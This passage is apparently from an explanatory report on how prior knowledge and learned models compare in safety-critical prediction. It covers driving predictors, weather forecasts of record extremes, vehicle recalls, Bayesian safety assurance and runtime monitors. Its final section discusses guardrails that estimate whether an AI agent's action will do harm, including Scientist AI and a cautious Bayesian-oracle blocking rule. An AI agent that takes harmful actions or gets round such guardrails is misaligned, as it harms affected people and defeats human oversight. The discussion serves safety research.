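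Adding a traffic rule does not necessarily help a network transfer to a new city. The drivable-ground prior made little difference when Schlauch and colleagues moved their networks between Boston and Singapore, perhaps because the rule holds in both cities and doesn't describe how they differ.

### Predicting safety from camera images

Some predictors create their own distribution shift. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, studied robots that steer directly from camera images. Their networks use the most recent images to estimate the probability that the robot will remain safe, for example that a racing car will stay on the track for a given number of frames. The networks do this without equations for the car's motion or measurements of its position or speed.

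In one design, a single network computes this probability directly from past images. In another, one network forecasts the camera images, and a second estimates whether the forecast situation is safe. The two-step design did better at long range, but small errors accumulate from one forecast image to the next, until the images no longer resemble the ones the second network was trained on. Its probabilities then become unreliable even if the track has not changed.

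Mao and colleagues address this by adjusting the second network while the robot is running, without new labels. They report high accuracy and substantially fewer false positives under distribution shift in two simulated tasks and with small camera-driven cars. The adjustment uses entropy minimisation, which favours more confident outputs. Changing an output from 60% to 90% cuts its entropy by about half, whether or not the car then stays on the track. This could make a wrong prediction more confident, so the probabilities still need to be checked against real outcomes, and Mao and colleagues add a separate calibration step based on conformal prediction.

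These experiments show that a network can be made more robust without explicit knowledge about motion. The researchers did not test whether such knowledge would work better, because they were interested in systems with no available model of motion.

### Forecasts of record-breaking weather

Weather archives are large enough to contain tens of thousands of record-breaking events. Forecasting also offers a clear contrast between stated and learned knowledge. Physics-based models calculate the weather from equations for the motion of the atmosphere, which remain valid when temperatures break records, whereas neural weather models learn from decades of past weather.

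A physics-based model is built on knowledge of physical laws, but unlike a Bayesian network, it has no probability tables, and a single run gives a single forecast. To get probabilities, forecasters run the model many times from slightly different starting conditions, producing a set of forecasts called an ensemble. Comparing such models with neural networks therefore tests the value of physical laws in extreme conditions, not the value of Bayesian methods.

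*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026) compares three neural networks (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues found the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed from 1979 to 2017 for each month at every location on a fine grid, then looked for later values that broke these records. On land, 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid point and time separately.

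Across all weather conditions, the networks were mostly more accurate than HRES. For record-breaking events, HRES was more accurate at almost every forecast range, and its lead was largest for forecasts of up to five days. The networks' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit near the most extreme value in the training data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks have a structural problem with extrapolation, which they attribute to the lack of physical principles. They expect neural networks that forecast probabilities to have similar difficulties.

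In Tandon (2026), *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Fischer calls the results a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher who was not involved, points out that the three networks are from an older generation that produces only one forecast at a time.

### Why a good average forecast misses records

A network trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record for a town is 41°C, and tomorrow has a 20% chance of reaching 43°C and an 80% chance of reaching 38°C. The average is 39°C. A network that correctly predicts this average will never forecast a record on such days, and its forecast will be 4 degrees too low whenever a record occurs. A single physics-based run represents one possible outcome, so it sometimes forecasts 43°C. It will correctly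 predict some records but also raise false alarms.

The rising errors have a similar explanation. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (*Beyond the record*, 2026) show that even a perfect forecast of the average can seem increasingly too low as researchers select more extreme outcomes. The pattern Zhang and colleagues found therefore does not prove that the networks cannot extrapolate.

In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, including the lead author of the original study, counted both kinds of mistake in forecasts for 2022. They compared HRES with three networks, using the same observations for all four, and combined forecasts from one to ten days ahead. The table converts their rates for heat into numbers per 1,000 records that occurred.

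| Forecast | Records caught | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 531 | 469 | 990 |
| GraphCast | 301 | 699 | 298 |
| Aurora | 268 | 732 | 112 |
| Pangu-Weather | 184 | 816 | 182 |

Compared with Aurora, HRES catches 263 more records but raises 878 more false alarms, or about 3.3 for each additional record. HRES is therefore the better choice if missing a record is more than 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. In the earlier example of the overtaking car, a collision is 1,000 times as bad as needless braking, so the same trade-off would clearly favor the predictor that misses fewer events. The gap in missed records was larger for wind, where HRES missed 62% and the networks missed between 90% and 96%.

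The ranking depended on how the score treated these mistakes. HRES generally came first when Biegert and colleagues scored only the occasions when a record occurred, because that ignores false alarms. At longer ranges, HRES came last under a score that can penalise false alarms three times as heavily as misses. After they corrected each forecast's systematic errors, neither type of forecast was consistently better. The earlier paper *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used such corrections and found the networks' forecasts generally more informative.

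This suggests that the networks had much of the relevant information but made forecasts that were too moderate. A forecaster could then catch more records by warning whenever a network's forecast comes close to the record. Zhang and colleagues had varied the warning threshold in a similar way and still found HRES better, so the disagreement is not fully resolved. The studies used different years and adjusted the forecasts differently.

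### Networks that forecast probabilities

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, made a fairer comparison by testing two neural ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on heat in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. For forecasts three days ahead, the networks also reduced the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, by 24% and 21%.

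The physics-based ensemble missed far fewer records after a simple statistical correction. Wessel and colleagues used forecasts from 2018 and 2019 to adjust the ensemble's average and spread for each location. The corrected ensemble missed 9% to 16% of the records, about as few as the networks did, although its Brier score improved by only 14%. Physical laws worked much better with a little data than alone, as in the earlier example of a network that corrects a braking formula.

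The results depend heavily on which data are treated as the true temperature. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the starting conditions of the European Centre's own forecasts, which combine measurements with a physics-based model and contained 795,818 heat records. ERA5, another reconstruction of the same year's weather, contained 622,799, and only 317,268 were in both. When judged against ERA5, the two neural networks lost most of their advantage over the physics-based ensemble and sometimes did worse than it. They did better again against 5,778 weather stations, but half of the station records were still hotter than every forecast in the neural ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based one.

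Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four neural ensembles on heat, cold and wind records, including those broken by wide margins, using a score that covers both the probability and the size of a record. In two-day forecasts, the networks beat the physics-based ensemble by 18% to 34% on heat records. Their lead grew to between 55% and 62% for temperatures at least two local standard deviations above the old record.

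This larger lead is weak evidence about real disasters. Only 28 cases in the data were that extreme, and some were probably part of the same heatwave. Most of the gain came from times when no such extreme occurred, because the physics-based ensemble predicted such extremes about eight times too often. In the 28 real cases, WeatherNext 2 had a larger error than the physics-based ensemble on another measure, which scores the whole forecast distribution. The evidence for cold is stronger, since all four networks also did better than the physics-based ensemble on the most extreme events that occurred. For wind, one network was clearly worse than the physics-based ensemble, and two others lost their advantage on the most extreme events at long range.

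These results contradict the expectation that neural networks must fail beyond the records in their training data, at least for temperature. They do not show that networks can do without physical knowledge. ERA5, on which most of these networks trained, is partly the product of a physics-based model, and the networks in these comparisons start each forecast from conditions that such a model helped to estimate. A local record may also fall within the range of a network's global training data, since a temperature that has never occurred in London may be common in Madrid. Physics World reports that the original study's team is now testing probabilistic networks too.

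### When the stated knowledge is wrong

A probabilistic model can instead fail because one of its explicit assumptions does not hold in the new situation. The corrected weather ensemble is a mild example. It assumes that temperatures follow a bell-shaped distribution around the forecast. This worked well for ordinary weather, but the ensemble predicted about 1.4 times as many heat records as occurred. Wessel and colleagues suspect that the bell shape puts too much probability on extreme temperatures. Predicting too many records leads to unnecessary warnings, but an assumption that made extremes too improbable would lead to missed warnings.

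The cut-in model by Talluri and colleagues may be another example, since they fitted its curve to faster traffic and at low speeds it lost its small lead over the formal distance rules. But neither this study nor the weather comparison was designed to test how a hand-built model performs in a new place.

The cyclist model described earlier could fail badly after such a move. Its only turning mode is to the left, which is the dangerous direction where traffic drives on the right, but in Britain the dangerous turn is to the right. Neither of the model's two modes fits that turn. One second into it, at 18 km/h and 45 degrees, the cyclist is 3.5 metres to the right of the straight path and 7 metres from where the turning mode would put them.

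A neural network trained on the same recordings would have the same gap, because they contain no right turns. Developers could fix both predictors by mirroring them or their training data. The gap is easier to find in the probabilistic model, since anyone who reads its list of modes can spot it before the car reaches Britain. To find it in the network, someone has to think of checking the recordings or testing a right turn.

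### What collision and recall records show

Official records of failures on real roads often include more detail about what the software predicted than about the kind of model that made the prediction. They also cover only cases that went wrong, so they cannot show whether neural or probabilistic predictors are safer.

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. The Board also found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing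 outside a crosswalk. It concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone.

The software did not account for the fact that people cross roads wherever they like, or that an object keeps moving in the same way when its label changes. At least the first failure looks more like a wrong design assumption than a gap in a network's training data, so it is a poor example to support the claim that networks are dangerous because they ignore prior knowledge.

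In March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco, and Cruise recalled the software of 300 vehicles the following month. The rear section of the bus had blocked the car's view of the front section, and the car kept reacting to the front section's predicted path even though the rear section was visibly slowing down. The prediction did not take into account that the two sections are joined and that the front therefore cannot drive on while the rear stops.

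In February 2024, Waymo recalled 444 vehicles after two collisions in Phoenix, minutes apart, with the same pickup truck. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle across two lanes. Waymo reported that its software had predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly because the pickup and the tow truck were oriented differently. The direction a vehicle faces is almost always good evidence of where it will go, but when a vehicle is being towed, the tow truck's movement is much better evidence.

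Zoox recalled the software of 270 robotaxis in May 2025 after a collision in Las Vegas. A car had approached the robotaxi's lane from the side. The robotaxi predicted that the car would pull out and steered to avoid it, but the car stopped and the two collided. The software gave too little weight to the possibility that a driver approaching a busy road will stop and give way. Whether a driver will stop is a matter of probability, unlike the physical constraint of a bus joint or a tow bar, so a safe response had to allow for the car either stopping or pulling out.

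In each case, the missing knowledge is obvious once someone has described the collision, but it would have been much harder to list in advance. A Bayesian network would have predicted the pickup's path correctly only if its designers had included a variable for whether a vehicle is being towed, and a neural network only if its training had covered such vehicles.

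## Judging whether a predictor is fit for a safety function

An assessor has to judge a predictor before its shortcomings cause collisions. The assessor may work for a regulator, a testing organisation or the manufacturer, and usually receives a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case for a context predictor has to cover how often the predictor fails, in which situations it fails most, and whether the system can detect an unreliable prediction. It also has to justify these claims, because the failures that matter are often too rare for anyone to estimate their rate by counting them.

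### Counting demands without a failure

In safety engineering, a demand is an occasion on which a system has to respond. For the overtaking car, a demand could be approaching a cyclist it could pass, and a failure could be the cyclist turning into the car's path after the car has started to overtake. The definition of failure has to include what the car does, because a single turn does not prove that a predicted 1% probability of a turn was wrong.

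Suppose the probability of failure per demand, p, must be below 1 in 10,000, and the assessor wants 95% confidence that it is. A uniform prior treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n demands without a failure, it gives:

P(p ≤ 0.0001 | no failure in n demands) = 1 − 0.9999^(n + 1)

This reaches 95% at 29,955 demands. If one demand fails, the total rises to about 47,400.

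An engineer who starts from the prior Beta(1, 10,000) needs only 19,956 demands without a failure. This prior is equivalent to adding 9,999 successful demands to the uniform prior, and it gives 63% confidence in the requirement before any testing. Earlier evidence, such as a long record from a very similar predictor, could justify it, but without such evidence the assessor would be accepting about 10,000 tests that were never run.

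Even 30,000 successful demands may provide little evidence of how well a predictor handles dangerous turns. If one cyclist in 1,000 turns, those demands include about 30 turns. A predictor that misses one turn in ten would fail in 1 of 10,000 demands, exactly at the limit, although it is poor at predicting turns, the task that matters most.

### The worst prior that the evidence allows

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, warn that a uniform prior can make the result dangerously optimistic. This can happen even though the prior puts the average failure probability at 50%, because it also implies that an inadequate predictor is probably so bad that it will fail early in testing. It gives almost no weight to predictors that are only slightly worse than required, which can pass thousands of tests.

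Zhao and colleagues instead use conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues first described in 2011. The engineer states only what the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that p is at most 1 in 100,000. Many priors fit that statement, and the method updates the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

If the requirement is 1 in 10,000, the worst prior puts 90% of its probability at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 10,000. A predictor in the second group is inadequate but as hard as possible to expose by testing. More generally, let θ be the engineer's confidence that p is at most ε, and let r be the required limit. After n demands without a failure, the confidence that p meets the requirement is at least:

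θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − r)ⁿ]

The table applies this formula and the earlier one to a limit of 1 in 10,000.

| What the engineer assumes before testing | Demands without failure for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Uniform prior | About 30,000 |
| Beta(1, 10,000) | About 20,000 |
| 63% confidence in 1 in 10,000, nothing else | No number is enough |
| 50% confidence in 1 in 100,000, nothing else | About 32,700 |
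| 90% confidence in 1 in 100,000, nothing else | About 8,300 |

The third row keeps only the 63% confidence in the requirement from the Beta(1, 10,000) prior. The worst prior then places the good predictors exactly at the limit and the bad ones just above it, and no amount of successful testing can separate them. The saving of 10,000 demands therefore came from the shape of the Beta distribution, which an engineer may have chosen only because it makes the calculation easy.

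The method still needs a defensible starting confidence, which Zhao and colleagues suggest obtaining from formal verification. This can prove that a network's decision stays the same for all inputs within a certain distance of a tested one. If these verified regions cover all but a share ε of the inputs that occur in use, and the network is right throughout them, its failure probability is at most ε. The engineer's confidence θ must then reflect any doubt about the verification software and about whether neighbouring inputs really have the same correct answer.

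This route is difficult for context prediction because neighbouring inputs can require different predictions, as with two images that differ only in a raised arm. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) adds that current verification methods can handle only small networks or changes to a few input dimensions.

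Conservative Bayesian inference can also start from some confidence that a system never fails, an idea from conventional software. Zhao and colleagues consider a version for neural networks, which starts from some confidence that the network has no errors that better training or a better design could remove. Bensalem and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, doubt that a perfect learned model exists for any real application, because failures are too easy to find.

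### Failure rates in each situation

These calculations assume that demands are independent and that the mix of situations stays the same. If the mix changes, a predictor that has passed its tests can become unsafe without a change to its software. Suppose it fails in 1 of 100,000 demands in clear weather and 1 of 1,000 in fog. If 1% of demands occur in fog, the overall rate is about 1 in 50,000. For a car with 20% of its demands in fog, the rate is about 1 in 4,800, which is about twice the limit.

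A single failure rate cannot represent this difference, however cautious its prior. *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025) therefore estimates a separate rate for each operating condition. These rates come from data on the whole fleet, and each car's own record shows how often it meets each condition. A manufacturer could then restrict or recall only the cars that drive in too much fog. Popov tested the method on invented examples because the accident databases he examined from the United States, Britain and Germany lacked the necessary detail.

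Herd and colleagues applied a similar method to a neural network that detects people in dashcam images. The network found 65.3% of 24,650 people over all conditions and about the same share on clear days, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. They estimate a 25% detection rate in such fog, using a prior worth two imaginary observations, one success and one failure. This weakness barely affects the overall figure because so few of the images show fog.

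Their estimate for fog rose only from 21.7% to 28.3% when they raised the prior's expected detection rate from 10% to 90%. It changed so little because the prior had a low weight. If the prior had counted as much as 20 observations, the same change would have raised the estimate from 16.7% to 54.8%. The researchers suggest that such results could justify collecting more data in fog or not using the system there.

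The division into situations is also prior knowledge, and it can be wrong. If the car's weather classifier wrongly adds 22 people from clear days to the foggy cases, and the network detected 14 of them, the estimated detection rate in fog rises from 25% to 43%. Herd and colleagues also note that misses may cluster in conditions that the division does not separate, such as dark clothing at night, and that some misses are more dangerous than others.

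Adding more conditions soon makes the testing impractical. Ten yes-or-no conditions create 1,024 situations. With the uniform prior, showing separately for each situation that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 31 million demands in total without a failure. Engineers have to decide which differences matter and which situations can share evidence, and they may have little data to guide them.

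### Monitors that can overrule a network

To avoid relying on the network alone, a system can include a second component that monitors the inputs, the predictions or the surrounding situation and switches the car to more cautious behaviour when the risk seems too high. SINADRA, for example, proposed Bayesian networks as on-board risk monitors.

A monitor helps less if it fails in the same situations as the predictor. If each fails in 1% of demands and their failures are independent, both fail together in 1 of 10,000 demands. But suppose 1% of demands occur in fog, where each component fails half the time, and each fails in 0.5% of the other demands. Each still fails in about 1% of all demands, but both fail together in about 1 of 400. Zhao and colleagues describe this dependence as an open problem for setting reliability targets for individual components.

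*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bayesian network to combine a neural network's output with a warning about unfamiliar inputs. In the paper's simulation, automated vehicles follow a human-driven one, and a neural network recognises speed-limit signs. A method called SafeML compares the colours in each image with those in training images of the sign the network predicted. If the colours differ significantly in a statistical test, the image counts as unreliable.

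The Bayesian network combines this warning with the vehicle's speed, the distance between vehicles and sensor quality. When speed and distance were within their limits and there was no warning, the most probable state was "fully safe", at 42%. With a warning, "critical ML failure" became the most probable state, at 54%, and the vehicle switched to simpler cruise control. Without the monitor, a misread sign could leave "fully safe" as the most probable state even when the vehicle was exceeding the real speed limit.

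The test covers only a few signs. The monitor flagged eight signs, two of which the network had read correctly. A single photograph usually has a narrower range of colours than a whole collection, which may explain some of the false alarms. Arshadizadeh and colleagues consider such false alarms acceptable because the fallback is safe, but they also report that SafeML occasionally misses unreliable inputs. The experiment shows that a Bayesian network can act on a warning, but it doesn't show that the warnings are reliable enough for use in a car.

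### Learned models that overestimate risk

Engineers can also learn the monitor's probabilities from data while keeping its structure explicit. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues, 2026) does this with interval hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model represents a system moving between states that the monitor cannot observe directly. In the interval version, each transition has a range of possible probabilities. The engineer uses domain knowledge, such as the laws of motion, to decide which transitions are possible, and a simulator supplies the data.

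The range narrows as data accumulate. If observations contain a transition k times in N visits to its starting state, the upper bound changes to:

new upper bound = (s × old upper bound + k) / (s + N)

The strength of a bound, s, works like a number of imaginary observations. Suppose the initial upper bound on the probability that a vehicle near a runway drives onto it is 99%, with a strength of 5. If the vehicle never drives onto the runway, the upper bound falls to 33% after ten visits to the state of being near it and 4.7% after 100. An ordinary model that uses observed frequencies would put the probability at zero in both cases.

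The monitor then calculates the highest risk that any combination of probabilities within the ranges allows. If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, this risk is never lower than the one an ideal monitor would calculate from the same observations. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the same kind of caution, but here it applies to each prediction while the system is running.

In a test with two robots, the ordinary hidden Markov model underestimated the risk in almost half the cases, while the interval model almost always overestimated it. Averaged over all possible alarm thresholds, the interval model missed 70.6% of dangers, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary model, but its false alarm rate was 21.4% instead of 17.1%. Most of the ordinary model's errors were small, but in an example that Skurka and colleagues designed to include rarely visited states, the ordinary model sometimes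 rated high-risk situations as low-risk.

The interval model also performed better than two monitors that learned from observations without a model of the system. This is weak evidence against neural networks in general, because one monitor was a linear regression and the other a neural method designed for systems without random behaviour.

The guarantee depends on having the right states. When the researchers left out some state variables in a test based on snakes and ladders, the interval model also underestimated some risks. In the larger of the two airport simulations with reported results, every monitor was far from the ideal one. Treating the probabilities more cautiously cannot make up for a missing variable, such as whether a vehicle is being towed.

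### Networks that forecast danger

*System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) uses neural networks as the monitors. One test system steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway or runway using camera images, and must keep it within 5 metres of the line. The monitor receives the steering network's recent outputs, the aircraft's recent deviations from the line and information about the conditions, and forecasts a distribution for the deviation over the next three seconds.

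The system can raise an alarm when the middle of this distribution exceeds the limit or, more cautiously, when the predicted chance of the deviation exceeding the limit is above 0.5%. The table shows the results of the best of the four networks for the distance limit and for a limit on the aircraft's heading.

| Limit and setting | Violations caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, middle value | 98.5% | 99.3% |
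| Distance, cautious value | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| Heading, middle value | 61.8% | 80.4% |
| Heading, cautious value | 93.2% | 30.8% |

For the heading limit, the cautious setting reduced missed violations from about 867 to 154 but increased false alarms from 345 to 4,809. That is about six additional false alarms for each additional violation caught, which would be worthwhile if a missed violation were 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. However, the monitor still missed almost 7% of violations. Even if its stated probabilities were correct, the real value would exceed the cautious value in 0.5% of all forecasts, and these could include many of the rare violations.

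Sharifi and colleagues trained the monitors on simulations that contained many violations. An assessor would have to ask whether real violations resemble the simulated ones, because a network used as a safety monitor has the same weakness as any other when its training data are unrepresentative.

### Prediction regions without a prior

Conformal prediction is another way to identify unreliable predictions. It turns the output of any predictor into a region that contains the correct answer with a chosen frequency. It needs no prior, only a set of past cases that the developer did not use for training.

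Suppose a network has predicted the positions of 99 cyclists one second ahead. The developer sorts the 99 distance errors from smallest to largest and uses the 95th as the radius of a circle around the predicted position of the next cyclist. If all 100 cyclists come from the same source, the new error is equally likely to take any place in the order, so the circle has a 95% probability of containing the cyclist's position. This holds even if the network is poor, although the circle may then be too large to be useful.

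*Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2021) applies the method to networks that predict whether a system will reach an unsafe state. A region can contain "safe", "unsafe" or both. If it contains both, the data do not determine which is correct, and the system can switch to a safe fallback. On most of the paper's six simulated systems, the networks were more than 99% accurate, and a related measure of uncertainty detected nearly all their errors.

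The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the past cases and the new one would be equally probable in any order. Successive moments of one drive violate this assumption because each depends on the one before. Cairoli and colleagues acknowledge this but report that coverage stayed close to the intended level on such data. However, those data came from the same simulated systems. A move to a new city could violate the assumption more seriously because the predictor's errors there may not resemble its earlier ones.

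Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over all cases. If 1% of situations are unsafe, a predictor that always answers "safe" is right 99% of the time, so its prediction regions can achieve 95% coverage while missing every unsafe one. A developer can calibrate separately on unsafe cases, but then needs at least 19 of them for a useful region at 95% coverage and 9,999 at 99.99%. Conformal prediction replaces the prior with an assumption about where the next case comes from, but it still needs data on rare dangers.

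### What the standards require

Traditional functional safety standards, such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles, deal mainly with hazards caused by malfunctions. But a network may be working as built when it gives a 0.01% probability to a turn that a cyclist is about to make. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, which arise from limited performance or an incomplete specification. It calls for developers to look for the conditions that trigger these failures, evaluate known hazardous scenarios, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from scenarios not yet identified.

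ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles, including safety requirements for AI components, their training data and testing, the assurance argument and monitoring after release. Neither document requires a predictor to contain an explicit prior or rules out neural networks. Much of the prior knowledge they call for belongs in the safety analysis. An engineer who lists towed vehicles as a hazard has to show that the car handles them, but can do so with a probability table, more training data or a rule that overrides the network.

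The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at the three highest of its four safety levels. This advice covers only fault correction and does not distinguish neural networks from other AI methods.

The standards leave much of the judgement to developers and assessors. Before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared, Bensalem and colleagues complained that standards and guidelines gave only high-level principles and left the methods open to interpretation. Herd and colleagues note that ISO 26262 allows arguments based on a component's record in use, but gives no method for constructing them for a learned component whose performance depends on context. A manufacturer can therefore follow the required process and still have to persuade the assessor that its prior, test situations and failure limit are reasonable.

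### What an assessor can read

The probabilistic model's interpretability is a more practical advantage than any it gets from the standards. An assessor can inspect the cyclist DBN variable by variable, and an expert can dispute any entry, such as a transition probability of zero, before the car drives. The assessor can also alter one probability and calculate how the prediction changes.

A neural network's weights do not allow this kind of review. Bensalem and colleagues point out that neurons have no clear meaning as variables, which also undermines some test methods borrowed from software engineering. For example, software testers can check that their tests have run every statement in a program. The equivalent check for a network, that the tests have activated every neuron, may have little to do with whether the predictor handles an unsignalled turn.

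The assessor can still examine much of the predictor besides its weights. They can check which situations the training data cover and alter inputs to test whether a raised arm changes the prediction. A limit built into the output layer is as easy to read as a rule in a Bayesian network. But these checks usually find only faults that someone already suspects, as with the right turns missing from the cyclist recordings.

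A readable model can still be wrong. The network that counted a raised arm and a look over the shoulder as separate evidence would seem reasonable to many readers. Readability helps only if a reader knows enough about traffic to notice the mistake and has time to look for it.

Models become harder to interpret as they grow. A formula that generates the entries of a large probability table is easier to read than the table but harder to judge. Training can also change what a variable represents, so its name may no longer describe it. If a developer trains a dynamic Bayesian network only to predict positions, a variable called "situation is critical" may come to represent whatever improves those predictions.

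An assessor could treat a successful review as a reason for more confidence before testing. In the earlier calculation, raising the initial confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 from 50% to 90% cut the required number of successful demands by about three quarters. But the assessor would need evidence that models that pass such a review fail that rarely. Zhao and colleagues describe the link between most development activities and a network's failure probability as an open problem, and expect that it will have to come from expert judgement and records of similar systems. A developer who wants credit for a Bayesian network's readability needs the same kind of evidence.

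## Predicting harm from the actions of AI systems

An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks on its own, also needs predictions about its context. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a guardrail, a separate predictor that estimates the probability that an action will do harm before the agent may take it. In the paper's example, an agent proposes to install a software patch. The context is the computers and people the patch would affect, and the guardrail estimates the probability that installing it does harm.

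Developers have few or no examples of the worst harms an AI agent could do, whereas they can record enough cyclists turning without a signal, even if that takes years. Letting the agent try a dangerous action could cause the harm they want to prevent. Data about ordinary actions often fit several theories of the world equally well, including theories that predict different outcomes for the dangerous action. The predicted probability of harm then depends largely on the prior probability assigned to each theory.

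### A posterior over theories

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI. Its world model generates explicit causal theories that could explain the data, and its inference machine estimates the probability of any answer to any question. The researchers intend neither part to have goals, so that the system has no incentive to distort its answers.

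The prior favours short theories, and the likelihood favours theories that fit:

p(theory | data) ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × p(data | theory)

A theory that is ten bits longer than its rival starts out about 1,000 times less probable, and overtakes it only if it makes the data more than 1,000 times as probable. The estimate of harm is the posterior predictive, which averages over the theories:

p(harm | action, data) = Σ p(harm | action, theory) × p(theory | data)

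Maximum-likelihood training can select one theory that fits the data and exclude another that fits equally well but predicts a disaster. A Bayesian average over theories includes both. Scientist AI would average over theories stated in ordinary or formal language, rather than over weights as a Bayesian neural network does, so an expert could read and dispute them.

Nobody can add up the predictions of every possible theory, so the inference machine is a neural network trained to approximate the sum. It can learn from cases that the world model generates, much as prior-data fitted networks learn from simulated tables. Bengio and colleagues compare this with Go, whose rules fit on one page but can generate unlimited practice games for a large network. Unlike the rules of Go, a theory of the world has to be learned from data. The researchers acknowledge that existing methods for sampling such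 theories have worked only in narrow domains with short theories, and that nobody has yet shown how to scale them.

The long-term plan is to train this system from scratch, but the short-term plan is to build a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing large AI model to generate explanatory hypotheses.

### When the average is too low

Suppose two theories remain. The first has a posterior probability of 0.9 and gives an action a 0.001 probability of harm. The second has a posterior probability of 0.1 and gives the same action a 0.3 probability of harm. The posterior-weighted average is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 0.031. A guardrail that blocks actions with a probability of harm above 0.05 would allow this one, although its probability of harm is six times that threshold if the second theory is true.

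An earlier paper offers a more cautious rule. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee whose members each hold a different theory, one of which is correct. A vote fails if the correct member is in the minority. Acting on the most pessimistic member's estimate is safe, but some members' theories may be far-fetched. The rule therefore listens only to theories that are plausible enough:

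1. Rank the theories by posterior probability, starting with the highest.
2. Keep a theory if its posterior probability is at least α times the total for that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. Use the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives.

In the example, if α is at most 0.1, the rule keeps the second theory, uses 0.3, and blocks the action. If α is larger, the rule drops the second theory and uses 0.001, which is even lower than the average. The rule is therefore cautious only if α is small enough.

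The proof specifies how small. Let δ be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If

α < δ × prior probability of the true theory

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule keeps the true theory at every step, and its estimate is never below the true probability of harm. This holds for every action and even when each observation depends on earlier ones. If both theories started with a prior probability of 0.5 and δ is 5%, α has to be below 0.025.

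A simpler rule picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. Here the products are 0.0009 and 0.03, so it also uses the predicted harm of 0.3. Its guarantee requires independent observations from an unchanging source and holds only after an unspecified amount of data.

Both guarantees assume that the true theory is among the candidates with a prior probability above zero, and that someone can calculate the posterior. If a theory's prior probability is zero, no amount of data can raise its probability, as with the zero in the cyclist model's table. The cautious rule also needs a bound on the true theory's prior probability, although nobody knows which theory is true. If that theory takes 100 bits to state, its prior could be around 10⁻³⁰. α would have to be smaller still, so almost any theory that predicted harm could block an action.

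More data would help separate the theories, but collecting it may itself be dangerous. If the agent took the action five times without harm, the second theory's posterior would fall from 10% to 1.8%, and a rule with α just below 0.025 would drop that theory. But if the second theory were true, the chance of at least one harmful outcome in those five trials would be 83%.

### The exploding bandit

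Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a small simulated game. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions, whose rewards depend on a hidden pattern of ten yes-or-no values. All 1,024 possible patterns are equally probable at the start. A reward above a certain level causes a simulated explosion, so the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous. They ran 10,000 games for each setting, with at most 25 steps per game.

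As α approached zero, the cautious rule blocked almost every action, which prevented explosions but earned little reward. With α close to one, it blocked few actions and the game often exploded. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail based on the plain average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. So the experiment does not show that the cautious rule is better in practice. With 1,024 equally probable patterns and a δ of 5%, the guarantee needs an α below about 0.00005, far below the middle values.

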